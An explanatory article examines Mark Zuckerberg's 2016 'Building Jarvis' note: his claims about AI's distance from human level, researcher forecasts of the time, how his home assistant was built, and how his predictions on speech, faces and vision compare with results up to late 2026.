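# Zuckerberg's 2016 "Building Jarvis" note and its judgement of how close AI was to human level

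## What did Zuckerberg say in 2016 about how close AI was to human level?

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), wrote in his note *Building Jarvis* that artificial intelligence (AI) is "both closer and farther off than we imagine". He expected computers to overtake people at seeing, hearing and language within a decade, but he thought that nobody yet knew how to build a machine that learns new skills by itself. The note, which he posted on Facebook on 19 December 2016, describes a home assistant he had programmed that year in about 100 hours and ends with this judgement on AI. The design magazine Dwell reprinted the full text as *Mark Zuckerberg Introduces His Smart Butler, Jarvis, to the World*.

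The assistant was his "personal challenge" for 2016. Zuckerberg had set a challenge every year since 2009, according to the South China Morning Post's *All Mark Zuckerberg's random New Year's resolutions of the past decade*. Earlier challenges included learning Mandarin and eating meat only from animals he had killed himself. He stopped setting them in January 2020, as the BBC reported in *Mark Zuckerberg decides to ditch new year personal challenge*. He announced the 2016 challenge on 3 January, according to Marquette University's archive of Zuckerberg transcripts (*Zuckerberg Facebook post about Announcing the 2016 Personal Challenge*, 2016). The announcement, which appears in the World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg's 2016 resolution*, sets out a plan for "a simple AI" like Jarvis, the digital butler in the Iron Man films. It would take voice commands, let friends in by recognising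 their faces, monitor his daughter's room and help him visualise data for work. By December he had a working system for lights, temperature, appliances, music and security. He had also resolved to run 365 miles that year, which took more of his time than building the assistant.

### What AI mostly was in 2016

Most AI systems in use in 2016 did pattern recognition, which means assigning an input, such as a photo or a sound clip, to the right category. Engineers usually built these systems by supervised learning. They collected many examples, had people label each one with the right answer, and fed the examples to a program with a very large number of adjustable values. After each example, the training procedure changed the values slightly to bring the program's next output closer to the label. After enough rounds, the program could usually label photos it had not been trained on as well.

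The method worked, within limits. In November 2015 Facebook (2015) announced progress on separating and naming the objects in a photo. It used a crowd of zebras to show why this is difficult, since the machine has only pixels where a person sees stripes. That month Harry McCracken profiled the company in the business magazine Fast Company. Bashar (2016) reposted the article on a university forum as *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's Bold Plan for the Future of Facebook*. At Facebook's AI laboratory in New York, McCracken watched a researcher point a webcam at a remote control. The software labelled it a turtle, and did the same with a computer mouse. A colleague was training a program on sentences such as "John picked up the football" so that it could answer where the football was. The total vocabulary was 50 words.

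### The January essay

Zuckerberg gave his view of AI in an essay on 27 January 2016, about three weeks into the project. CNNMoney's *Mark Zuckerberg says there's nothing to fear from artificial intelligence* (2016) gives the date, and a blog copy, *Mark Zuckerberg's Words on AI* (2016), has the full text. CNNMoney and Latin Post (2016) quoted its key sentences in the same words.

Zuckerberg's main contrast was that AI was good at recognising patterns and bad at common sense. He wrote that engineers had reduced diagnosing a melanoma, transcribing speech and tagging a friend in a photo to pattern recognition, though these look like different tasks, and had taught AI each one with thousands of examples. He used "common sense" to mean the ability to apply knowledge from one area to another, as people do when they face a new problem. Researchers call this transfer. He considered AI's need for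 thousands of examples a less important weakness, though people rarely need that many to learn something new.

His best guess at a remedy was unsupervised learning, which means training on unlabelled data. He compared supervised learning to showing a child a picture book and naming everything in it. In unsupervised learning, the child gets the book without the names, and may learn to turn the pages or discover that the book falls when dropped. A machine that learned this way could anticipate events and predict the effects of its actions, and he thought any real Jarvis would need those abilities in order to converse or plan. His description was broader than the technical meaning of unsupervised learning. Researchers usually class trial and error, such as dropping a book to see what happens, as reinforcement learning (learning from rewards and penalties). They now usually call predicting hidden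 or future parts of the data self-supervised learning.

Leading researchers shared the guess. Yann LeCun ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and according to the Fast Company profile, Zuckerberg had some of its staff sit near him at headquarters so he could learn from them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who was not involved in Facebook's research, told Scientific American in 2016 that better unsupervised learning was "a crucial key towards human-level AI". He too thought machines were a very long way from having common sense.

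Zuckerberg then rejected as "incorrect" the idea that cheaper computing would automatically produce human-level AI. People who expected this relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. He argued that nobody understood how general learning works, and that until someone did, no amount of computing power would create an AI that could do everything a person can.

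Zuckerberg makes two claims in this passage without separating them. One is that computing power is not enough without a suitable method of learning. The other is that people must understand general learning before a machine can do it. Engineers might find a method that works at large scale without knowing why it works, which would disprove the second claim but not the first. The novelist William Hertling objected on his website that the passage misrepresented the relevance of Moore's law to AI. He was at least partly right, because cheap computing could speed up the search for a method even if it could not replace one.

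### The forecast about the senses

The January essay gives no date for general AI, describing it only as "quite a ways off". Zuckerberg gave a timeframe for perception three months later, on Facebook's earnings call of 27 April 2016, when an analyst asked where the company's newer machine-learning work might reach users. According to Facebook's *Q1 FY2016 Earnings Call Transcript* (2016), he replied that the biggest aim was computer services with better perception than people, and he named seeing, hearing and language. He thought it "possible" to have computers better than people at each of them in the next five to ten years, but added that this "doesn't mean that the computers will be thinking or be generally better".

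The reason he gave was that Facebook's software could not tell what a photo, a video or a linked article was about, so it ranked posts by signals such as a user's friends and favourite pages. Software with human-level perception could rank posts by their content. The trade publication BigDATAwire, in *AI to Surpass Human Perception in 5 to 10 Years, Zuckerberg Says* (2016), took the forecast to mean between 2021 and 2026.

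Zuckerberg repeated the forecast in firmer words in the December note. He added touch to the list of senses, changed "better" to "more accurate", which is easier to measure, and wrote that "we'll have" what he had called possible in April. He said the year's work had made him more confident. He referred to the forecast as one he had made before, so the ten years arguably ended in April 2026, though counting from the note would move the deadline to December.

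The Boys Who Cried AI entry *Mark Zuckerberg*, labelled AGIRecord, wrongly attributes a bolder version of the forecast to *Building Jarvis* and an unspecified follow-up Q&A. The entry lists a 2016 prediction as incorrect. In its version, AI would pass human level at vision, hearing, language and "general cognition" within ten years. The phrase "general cognition" does not appear in the note. Zuckerberg used it in his interview with McCracken for Fast Company, and Business Insider India's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing* (2015) quoted it on 16 November, thirteen months before the note. He was describing "one of our goals" for a research team of 50 people.

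The quotation is genuine, but it dates from 2015 and states an aim. It shows that Zuckerberg once put general cognition on the same five-to-ten-year list as the senses. By April 2016 he had explicitly removed it, and in December he argued that it was far away. Counting the absence of general cognition as a failure of the December note would therefore attribute to him the opposite of what he wrote there.

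### The argument at the end of the note

Zuckerberg began his closing argument by writing that the language, face-recognition and speech software in Jarvis were "all variants of the same fundamental pattern recognition techniques". He explained that a computer shown many examples of something can recognise it accurately. This is a fair description of those three, but it fits reinforcement learning less well, and he had also listed that among Jarvis's techniques.

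He then said that nobody yet knew how to make a computer apply an idea from one field to an unrelated one. Earlier in the note, he had given some modest evidence for this. A speech recogniser trained on people talking to a search engine does worse on people talking to each other, and recognising speech from across a room is a different problem from recognising it at close range. If such small changes of setting reduce accuracy, transfer between unrelated fields looks remote. He concluded that general systems were further off than they might seem.

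He wrote that about 100 hours of programming had given him "a pretty good system" that understood him and could do many things, but that another 1,000 hours would probably not give him one that could learn completely new skills on its own, unless he made a fundamental breakthrough along the way. In January he had said that more computing would not close the gap, and he now said the same of more engineering with existing methods.

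The figure of 1,000 hours is a guess about one programmer with the tools of 2016, so it adds little to the argument, which depends mainly on the premise about transfer. The exception for a breakthrough also makes the claim hard to refute, because if someone had built a self-teaching assistant two years later, Zuckerberg could have called that the breakthrough. Even if every premise is true, we can't infer from the argument how long it would take to find what is missing.

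Zuckerberg never defined human level. He variously compared AI with everything a person can do, the AIs in films, the ability to learn new skills unaided, and "real intelligence", and a machine could meet one of these standards but not another. In January he wrote that AI could already diagnose diseases, drive cars and search for planets better than people, but in December he listed driving cars, curing diseases and discovering planets as things AI was "closer to being able to do" than most people expected. He cited no evidence of what most people expected, or of what "we imagine".

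### What researchers expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) provides good evidence of what one group of machine learning researchers expected. It reports a survey, conducted between 3 May and 28 June 2016, of researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21 percent) responded. The paper came out after Zuckerberg's note.

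Most respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that machines without human help could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three points on a curve of rising probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a full curve to each set of answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent after 45 years, or in 2061, and 10 percent after nine years. (Where they compare their result with another survey, they put the date at 2057.)

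The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. A smaller group of respondents was asked a logically similar question, when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. On average, they put the chance at 50 percent only after 122 years. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. Given this spread, "far off" is hard to interpret without a fixed definition.

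Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and respondents expected 20 of them within ten years. These five bear on Zuckerberg's claims:

| Milestone | Median forecast, in years from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 7.8 |
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 8 |
| Recognise a new kind of object after one labelled image | 9.4 |
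| Play a random computer game like a novice after less than ten minutes' practice | 12.4 |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 43.4 |

Zuckerberg's forecast about the senses looks ordinary next to these figures. The medians for speech and translation fall around 2024, within his window, so the people who would be surprised that AI was "closer" were presumably the wider public, whom the survey did not cover. He sounded more pessimistic about learning than the researchers were about small cases of it. They expected software that could learn an unfamiliar game in minutes by about 2028, though it would be allowed to train on other games first. They expected AI to handle the full range of human tasks around the middle of the century or later, which agrees with his "far off".

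Other surveys gave similar dates. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They used an easier standard, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median respondent gave even odds of one by 2040 to 2050. In late 2019, three years after the note, the researchers surveyed for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) still gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

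Four claims in the note, and one in the January essay, are definite enough to test:

- By 2026 at the latest, AI systems would be more accurate than people at vision, hearing, touch and language.
- AI was closer than most people expected to driving cars, curing diseases, discovering planets and understanding media.
- Nobody in 2016 knew how to make a machine carry an idea from one domain into a completely different one.
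- A machine that learns completely new skills on its own would take a fundamental breakthrough, and more work with existing techniques would probably not produce one.
- More computing power could not produce an AI able to do everything a person can until someone had worked out how general learning works (January essay).

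## Which parts of his home assistant were easy, which were hard, and what has changed since?

Zuckerberg spent longer connecting the devices in his house than programming the AI, which he had not expected. The AI was easier because he could use software that Facebook's engineers had already written to recognise speech and faces. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict vast amounts of text and then to follow instructions, have since made both jobs easier. They seem to have helped less with getting an assistant to recognise spoken requests correctly and carry them out every time.

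### Connecting the devices

Zuckerberg had a Crestron system for the lights, thermostat and doors, Sonos speakers that played music from Spotify, a Samsung television and a Nest camera for watching his daughter, Max. Each used its own protocol for exchanging messages. A program normally controls a device through an API, the set of commands the device accepts from other programs. Zuckerberg had to reverse-engineer some of these APIs, working out the commands without instructions from the maker, before he could turn on a light from his computer.

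Daniel Terdiman (2016), in *At Home With Mark Zuckerberg And Jarvis*, described a visit to the house for Fast Company shortly before the note came out. He put the whole project at 100 to 150 hours and reported that most of that time went into connecting the systems. Some of the difficulty was specific to Zuckerberg, whose home network was part of Facebook's corporate network. Every device on it needed a Facebook security certificate, a digital credential that identifies the device, and internet-connected fridges don't come with one.

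Most appliances had no internet connection. A remote-controlled power socket can turn a lamp on and off, but a modern toaster won't hold the bread down while the power is off. So Zuckerberg found a 1950s toaster that he could load in advance and start by switching on the socket. A food dispenser for his dog and a cannon that fired grey T-shirts also needed hardware changes.

He concluded that assistants like Jarvis would reach more homes only if more devices went online and the industry agreed on common APIs and standards. In 2022 the Connectivity Standards Alliance, a trade group that includes Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung, released the first version of such a standard, called Matter. A company that builds a lamp to the standard can make it work with all of those companies' systems without writing separate code for each.

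The alliance is still filling gaps in Matter. It announced version 1.6 on 17 June 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *Matter 1.6 and Product Security 1.1 officially announced*). This version lets people set up a device by tapping it with a phone and makes it easier to share one device between systems such as Apple's and Google's (iClarified, 2026, *Matter 1.6 Brings NFC Setup, Joint Fabric, and Smarter Thermostats*). Version 1.6.1 lets a controller switch a group of lamps with one message but adds no new types of device (Schock, 2026, *Matter Server 9.3*).

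The release notes of Home Assistant, a free program for running devices of many makes together, suggest how much Matter leaves out. The program gained support for Matter cameras only in November 2026. The same release added 38 integrations, which are pieces of code that each link the program to a particular product or service (Nijhof, 2026, *2026.11*). The next month's release added 15 more (Nijhof, 2026, *2026.12*). People are therefore still writing such code one piece at a time, as Zuckerberg did, but now every owner of a product can use what one person writes for it.

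Some manufacturers have commercial reasons to limit access. An engineer who blogs as jessfraz complained that Control4, which sells home systems through dealers, charges a recurring fee for a tier that includes the link to Apple's HomeKit. Companies can still keep their products closed when a standard exists, and a standard doesn't let software operate a toaster with a mechanical lever.

### Agents that do the connecting

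For people with some technical skill, AI agents have probably cut the work more than Matter has. An agent is an AI model that uses tools such as code, websites or devices to carry out a task over many steps. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, gave an example on the podcast No Priors in March 2026. According to Versolexis's transcript, he told an agent he thought he had Sonos speakers and asked it to find them. The agent scanned his home network, found the speakers, which had no password, and searched the web for the commands they accept. It offered to try one, and music played in his study. His interviewer, Sarah Guo, estimated that this took three prompts.

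Karpathy then had the agent take over his lights, heating, shades, pool, spa and security system. It replaced six phone apps, according to *Andrej Karpathy says he uses an AI agent named Dobby* (2026), a Business Insider report. Zuckerberg also had Sonos speakers, so the two accounts are easy to compare, although he did not say which APIs he had to reverse-engineer. The agent also had the advantage of web search, so it could use whatever other people had already worked out about the speakers.

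Karpathy, an expert, said few people would do this yet because it still involved some programming by prompt. He expected it to become trivial within one to three years. He spent about a week on the project and did not give it access to his email or calendar, mainly out of caution about security and privacy.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in July that he kept hearing similar anecdotes. He explained that programmers could always reverse-engineer home devices, but it was rarely worth the effort, particularly since a manufacturer might change an undocumented API at any time and break the result. When an agent can write the code with little effort from the owner, the owner can throw it away and have the agent start again. One of Zuckerberg's reasons for not releasing Jarvis was that the code was too closely tied to his own house, which matters less if an agent can write new code for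 each house.

Agents can also help with upkeep. In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Bhutani (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude access to a home system full of duplicate integrations and broken automations. He found that Claude audited and debugged it better than he could have.

Easier connection also creates security risks. A software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with the company's servers. When he extracted the token that proved he owned his vacuum, the servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He could have used their cameras and microphones to spy on people, but he reported the fault instead. The flaw was in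 DJI's servers, and the coding assistant made it easier to find. The certificates Zuckerberg had to deal with were inconvenient, but they protected against insecure devices like these.

### Understanding a command

Once his computer could control the house, Zuckerberg programmed it to follow commands, starting with text messages. The first version looked for keywords, so a message containing "bedroom", "lights" and "on" turned on the bedroom lights. Keyword matching fails when people use different words for the same thing. Zuckerberg said "living room" where his wife, Priscilla Chan, said "family room", so he built a way to teach Jarvis new words and concepts.

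An LLM can already treat the two phrases as likely synonyms, because its training text often uses them that way. But some houses have both rooms, so someone still has to specify whether the phrases mean the same room in a particular house. One sentence in the LLM's instructions is enough.

Context was harder. When Zuckerberg asked for more air conditioning in "my office", he meant a different room than Chan did when she said the same thing. If a request to play music didn't name a room, the music could start in Max's room during her nap. Terdiman recounted that, for a while, Jarvis prepared the house for television by turning off all the downstairs lights, including those in the office where Chan was working. Jarvis had to identify who was speaking and where they were, and Zuckerberg used cameras to help locate them.

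LLMs don't remove this problem. A model that receives only the words "turn it up in my office" can't tell whose office it is. The software around it has to identify the speaker and the room and add both to the model's input, so a home still needs microphones, cameras or other sensors. Once the model has this information, the programmer no longer has to write a rule for every combination of speaker, room and request.

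### Three requests involving Adele

Music defeated the keyword system altogether. There are too many songs, artists and albums to list, and small changes in wording alter the meaning. Zuckerberg illustrated this with three requests:

| Request | What the person wants | Why keywords mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "play someone like you" | One particular song, which Adele recorded | Her name is missing, and "someone like" suggests a recommendation |
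| "play someone like adele" | Music by a similar artist | The name points to Adele's own songs |
| "play some adele" | A playlist of her best songs | "Play" and "adele" also appear in the second request |

A rule that "someone like" means a recommendation would handle the second request, but for the first it would make Jarvis look for artists similar to "you". A programmer could fix this by adding an exception for that song title, but other titles would need exceptions too, and the list would never be complete.

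Zuckerberg used positive and negative feedback instead. He did not publish the procedure, but in a simple version, the program would guess which of the three kinds of request it had received and act on the guess. It would strengthen the connection between that wording and that kind of request if the user accepted the music, and weaken it if the user objected. After enough corrections, "someone like" followed by an artist's name would lead to a recommendation, while the full title would lead to the song.

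An LLM can usually make the distinction without corrections from the household. Its training text contains many mentions of "Someone Like You" as a song by Adele, and many sentences that use "someone like" before a person's name to make a comparison. The model processes the whole request, including the word order, so the last word can change how it interprets the earlier ones. It then turns the request into a command with a fixed format, such as an action ("play song") and a title. In a small system of this kind that Ilan Lenzner built for a robot vacuum, Claude converts "clean the kitchen" into a structured action, and an ordinary program sends it to the machine.

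This lets people make requests that Jarvis would have been slow to learn from Zuckerberg's feedback. Sonos is testing an assistant called 27voice, which Pero (2026) tried in *Sonos' New Voice Assistant Is Fine for Music but Bad at Spelling*. It found the Beastie Boys album when asked for the one with a jet on the cover. It also found the Strokes record with a woman on the cover, although the American edition has a different picture, and played on every speaker except the soundbar when asked.

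### The door

Zuckerberg installed several cameras at different angles at his door, because the software could not recognise people from the back of the head. A server continuously checked the images for a face, a step called face detection. If it found one, it then ran face recognition to identify the person. Detection is simpler than recognition, so running it first avoids trying to identify someone in every frame of an empty path.

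Jarvis then checked the name against a list of people Zuckerberg was expecting. If the name was there, it let the visitor in and told Zuckerberg they had arrived. This check is an ordinary rule that involves no AI, but it kept Jarvis from opening the gate to every acquaintance it recognized. It would not help if the software mistook a stranger for an expected guest.

The recognition step was relatively easy for Zuckerberg because Facebook had spent years learning to identify people's friends in photos. Karpathy's security camera also works in two steps. Software detects a change in the picture, and then a vision model, Qwen, examines the video. In one example, Karpathy received a picture with a message that a FedEx truck had pulled up. Jarvis could only match a face to a name, whereas a general vision model can describe a visitor or vehicle that nobody prepared it for.

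### How reliable were the commands?

Zuckerberg added voice commands after text commands, and the voice commands worked less well in the demonstration Terdiman saw. Zuckerberg typed commands to turn the lights off and on, and both worked. When he spoke to the phone app he had built, it took four attempts to turn the lights off. "Wow, that's like the most fails that it's ever had," he said. He also had to ask twice to raise the volume and twice to stop the music. Jarvis converted speech to text before interpreting it, and the typed commands had worked, so the problem seems to have been in the speech recognition. One demonstration can't establish an error rate, and Zuckerberg said this one was unusually bad.

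Amazon and Google have since rebuilt their home assistants around LLMs, as Alexa+ and Gemini for Home. Most of the evidence on their reliability is reviewers' impressions, so they can't be compared precisely with Jarvis or the older assistants. Pero wrote in November 2026 that both systems had "quirks", but he preferred Gemini for Home to the Sonos assistant on a cooking question because it set out the pros and cons of brining pork.

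He describes his test of the Sonos assistant, then in early access, in more detail. When he asked for calm music to work to, it played Kurt Vile, a reasonable choice. He then asked for something without lyrics, and it wrongly told him to reconnect his Spotify account. On the second try it chose the theme from *The Pink Panther* but didn't start it, so he had to press play in the app. Starting a song is among the simplest jobs for a home assistant, and Jarvis did it in front of Terdiman.

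Zuckerberg reported in 2016 that he could tell Jarvis "that's not light, play something light", and that it would change the music at once and remember the correction. He knew of no commercial product that could handle such open-ended requests. Ten years later, Pero tested a commercial assistant that struggled with almost the same exchange. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the commercial assistant, since it was unfinished, while Zuckerberg was describing his own work in a house he had set up himself.

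Mishearing has not disappeared either. Pero asked the Sonos assistant how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". Three times, it told him that a strawberry is a fruit and contains no rupees, although he was speaking clearly in a quiet room. When he explained that he meant the letter, it answered two. (There are three.)

Unlike keyword systems, LLMs can also invent devices, because they generate their answers instead of matching words against a fixed list. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gave a very small model a list of three devices it could control. The model correctly turned "about a third" into 33, which a keyword system could do only if someone had programmed that phrase. It then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist, where a keyword system would have found no match. Commercial assistants use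 much larger models, which should make this mistake less often, and a programmer can block it by checking each command against the list before sending it on.

### Text or voice

Zuckerberg was surprised by how often he typed to Jarvis when he could have spoken. Typing disturbed the people around him less, and he could read a written reply when he wanted to. He told Terdiman that a talking assistant is "demanding the floor". He preferred speech for things that involved everyone in the room, such as music, and when he wanted to be quick. Speech also made Jarvis feel more like a presence in the house, and he found himself adding jokes.

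From this he concluded that AI products could not rely on voice alone, and that "we'll all communicate with bots like Jarvis". Fortune (2016) contrasted his view with the technology industry's enthusiasm for voice after the success of Amazon's Echo speaker. Zuckerberg had a commercial interest in this conclusion, because Facebook owned Messenger and WhatsApp and wanted developers to build bots for Messenger.

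Zuckerberg was right about the importance of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people mainly type to, are now among the most widely used software in the world. Karpathy sends his home agent WhatsApp messages, though he could have given it a voice. Voice still has the speed advantage Zuckerberg described, and Guo mentioned a team of engineers who wear microphones and whisper instructions to their coding agents all day.

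His advice to developers has held up less well. He thought it "much better" to put a bot on a platform like Messenger than to build a new app, but ChatGPT became popular through its own website and app. Messaging platforms do have a role, particularly for companies. Meta's AI agents for businesses reached more than a million business users on its messaging apps in the second quarter of 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent*).

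### Zuckerberg's agent in 2026

On Meta's earnings call of 29 July 2026, Zuckerberg put a date on the expectation that everyone would talk to bots, predicting that within five years "billions of people" would each have a personal agent that understands their goals and helps with their finances, health, relationships and homes. As Stanciuc pointed out, this is also a business plan. Meta hopes to earn enough from such agents to justify its spending on AI. Its free cash flow had just fallen by 91 percent to $784 million for the quarter. Whether the forecast comes true by July 2031 may depend on how much a chatbot must do to count as an agent.

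Zuckerberg described his own agent in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that AsiaOne's *Zuckerberg manifesto sketches out Meta's ambitions for world-changing AI technology* (2026) dates to 10 August. The agent points out interesting information and helps him prototype ideas. It monitors his sleep, watches him exercise and gives him feedback. When he bakes with his daughter at weekends, it plans recipes, orders ingredients and makes suggestions as they work.

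The description is a short passage in an essay that promotes Meta's plans, and it does not include how often the agent gets things wrong. It mentions none of the jobs he built Jarvis to do, such as controlling the lights or opening the gate, although he lists home management among the things everyone's agent will handle. One of the new uses resembles something he wanted in 2016, when he hoped to connect Jarvis to his Big Green Egg, a barbecue, so that it could help him cook. He expected that to take even more hacking than the T-shirt cannon. The 2026 agent helps in the kitchen by planning, shopping and giving advice, none of which requires controlling the oven.

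## Did his forecasts about the senses, driving, medicine and astronomy come true?

The forecast about the senses came true only in part. By late 2026, software made fewer errors than ordinary listeners when transcribing a single speaker, read printed text as well as people did, and compared faces as well as professional examiners. It still did worse than people at counting objects and at following a line through a tangle, and there is no agreed test for touch. Zuckerberg's vaguer claims about driving and planets have held up well. In medicine, the evidence that AI helps with diagnosis is stronger than the evidence that it cures diseases.

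The ten years can be counted to April or December 2026, and the choice matters most for vision, where some scores rose steeply between the two dates. We can leave out taste and smell, since Business Insider India quoted Zuckerberg in 2015 as "not that worried about" them.

Whether a system is "more accurate than people" depends on which people, which task, what conditions and how errors are counted. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) shows how much the choice of people matters, in an experiment with one Czech speaker whose speech is severely impaired. Eight listeners who had never met the speaker transcribed 25 utterances and got almost nothing right. Four of the speaker's assistants did better, and the best of them clearly beat a speech recogniser adapted to the speaker's voice.

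### Hearing

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with a correct one, count the wrong, missing and extra words, and divide by the length of the correct transcript:

Word error rate = (wrong + missing + extra words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

If someone says "dim the lights in here" and the software writes "dim lights in hear", it has missed one word and got another wrong, so its error rate is two out of five, or 40 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because added words also count as errors, and software can add any number of them.

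Zuckerberg wrote in the note that "no AI system is good enough to understand conversational speech just yet". Two months earlier, Microsoft's researchers had apparently announced the opposite in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). They tested their system on recorded telephone calls from Switchboard, in which strangers talk to each other, and CallHome, in which people call friends and family. Professional transcribers had error rates of 5.9 percent on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome. Microsoft's system scored 5.8 and 11 percent, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025).

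These margins are tiny, and the human figures were open to challenge. To measure how professionals ordinarily perform, Microsoft had put the calls through its weekly transcription process, in which a second listener corrects the first one's work. The paper cites earlier work on a different set of calls, in which extremely careful transcribers had error rates of 4.1 to 4.5 percent and quick ones 9.6 percent. Whether a system matched human transcribers could therefore depend on how quickly they worked.

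A rival group then had people transcribe the calls again. It concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that machines had not yet reached parity with people on Switchboard, and that parity was "a distant dream" on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and family. Almost all the training recordings resembled Switchboard, and machines lost more accuracy than expert transcribers did when switching to CallHome.

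Zuckerberg's remark is compatible even with Microsoft's result. He was writing about understanding, and an accurate transcript doesn't show that a system can work out what the speaker wants. He also explained that speech recognition depends partly on predicting the next word, which is harder in unstructured conversation. Microsoft had shown that a system built for telephone calls could transcribe them about as well as a professional transcriber, but following a family's conversation across a kitchen is much harder.

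Machines now transcribe noisy recordings of one speaker much more accurately than people do. In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe English recordings averaging 11 seconds, which they could pause and replay. In the noisy recordings, the noise ranged from slightly louder than the voice to much quieter.

| Transcriber | Words right, clean recording | Words right, noisy recording |
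|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |

People therefore made nearly three times as many errors in noise as Parakeet, the best system in that condition. The paper describes the listeners only as coming from diverse backgrounds, and professional transcribers might have done better. The averages also hide a failure that people don't have, which is that Whisper models sometimes got stuck repeating themselves. In one case, from a larger set of recordings, this produced an error rate of more than 2,000 percent. De Oliveira and colleagues limited the effect of such failures by never letting a score fall below zero.

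Dictation systems can still miss many words when speech is unusual. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), published in November, found that current systems had error rates of 0.8 to 2.5 percent on normal speech. When people whispered, four of the systems left out 26 to 32 percent of the words, while the others left out at most 3 percent. In one of the four, a separate program that decides whether anyone is speaking caused much of the problem. When the researchers made it less strict, the share of missing words fell from 32.2 to 5.7 percent.

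Overlapping voices are a more basic problem. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) links some of the highest error rates to people talking at once, because the systems tend to capture only one of them. *Challenges in Automated Processing of Speech from Child Wearables* (2025) found that people were better than software at telling who was speaking in recordings from devices that children wore. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed speech and false detections, a second human annotator averaged 69.8 and the best version of a Whisper-based system averaged 53.6. For children other than the one wearing the device, the scores were 60.4 and 20.6. Newer systems may have narrowed the gap.

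Performance on accented speech is harder to judge, because human transcribers also struggle with unfamiliar accents. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* points out that even the "correct" transcript of a conversation is written by a person. The forecast about hearing has come true for transcribing one voice under most conditions, but the evidence doesn't support it for a room full of people.

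### Faces

Zuckerberg considered face recognition a particularly difficult kind of object recognition, because two faces look more alike than, say, a sandwich and a house. Software matched experts at recognizing faces within about a year of the note.

The main evidence is a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and three universities. Participants and four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017 compared 20 pairs of face photos chosen to be extremely difficult, according to Bisson (2018). People rated each pair from +3 (strong support that the photos showed the same person) to −3. The professional examiners used their own laboratories and tools, while students worked on a preset computer, according to *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*. The newest algorithm scored above the median examiner. Combining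 an examiner's judgement with an algorithm's gave better results still, and beat two examiners working together, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers find combination of human experts and algorithms most accurate*.

Software also improved quickly at searching photo collections too large for a person to check by eye in a reasonable time. NIST tested 127 algorithms and found that software became 20 times better between 2014 and 2018 at finding a match in a database.

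Police and passport offices often have a person check the software's suggestions, but even professional examiners make mistakes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an experiment in which examiners saw a photo beside the eight most similar images from a collection of more than a million. They answered correctly about 70 percent of the time when the matching person was among the eight. In another experiment, better algorithms made the examiners' task harder because the wrong candidates looked more like the target.

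The forecast was therefore right about faces, at least compared with the typical examiner. It is less clear how machines compare with "super-recognisers", people who are exceptionally good at identifying faces. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* notes that researchers don't agree on how to identify such people and have no definitive figure for how much better they are than average.

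### Counting, tracing and telling things apart

Many of the visual tasks that people find easiest remained difficult for AI in 2026. In January, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BabyVision* with 388 questions that depend as little as possible on language or knowledge, such as following a path through a maze, counting stacked blocks or finding the shadow that fits an object. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 percent. On a 20-question version, Gemini scored about 20 points below six-year-olds.

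Chen and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the models' tendency to turn a picture into words. A person can follow one curve by eye as it crosses others, but a model tends to describe the curve as a series of steps ("goes left, then down") and may continue along the wrong line at a crossing. Gemini scored 13.2 percent on connecting objects by tracing lines, while adults scored 89.5 percent.

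Six months later, the overall gap had almost disappeared under different conditions. ProPakistani reported scores of 90.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 88.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. These models could use Python to enlarge or measure parts of an image. Allowing this seems reasonable, since Zuckerberg's forecast was about AI systems and didn't require them to work as eyes do. But it means the July scores don't show how much the models' own vision had improved.

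Models have improved less at tracing lines and paths than at other visual tasks. *ResVision* (November 2026) describes a method of resizing images and inspecting details in context. The method raised four models' average accuracy to 90 percent on BabyVision's pattern questions, but only to 51 percent on its tracing questions.

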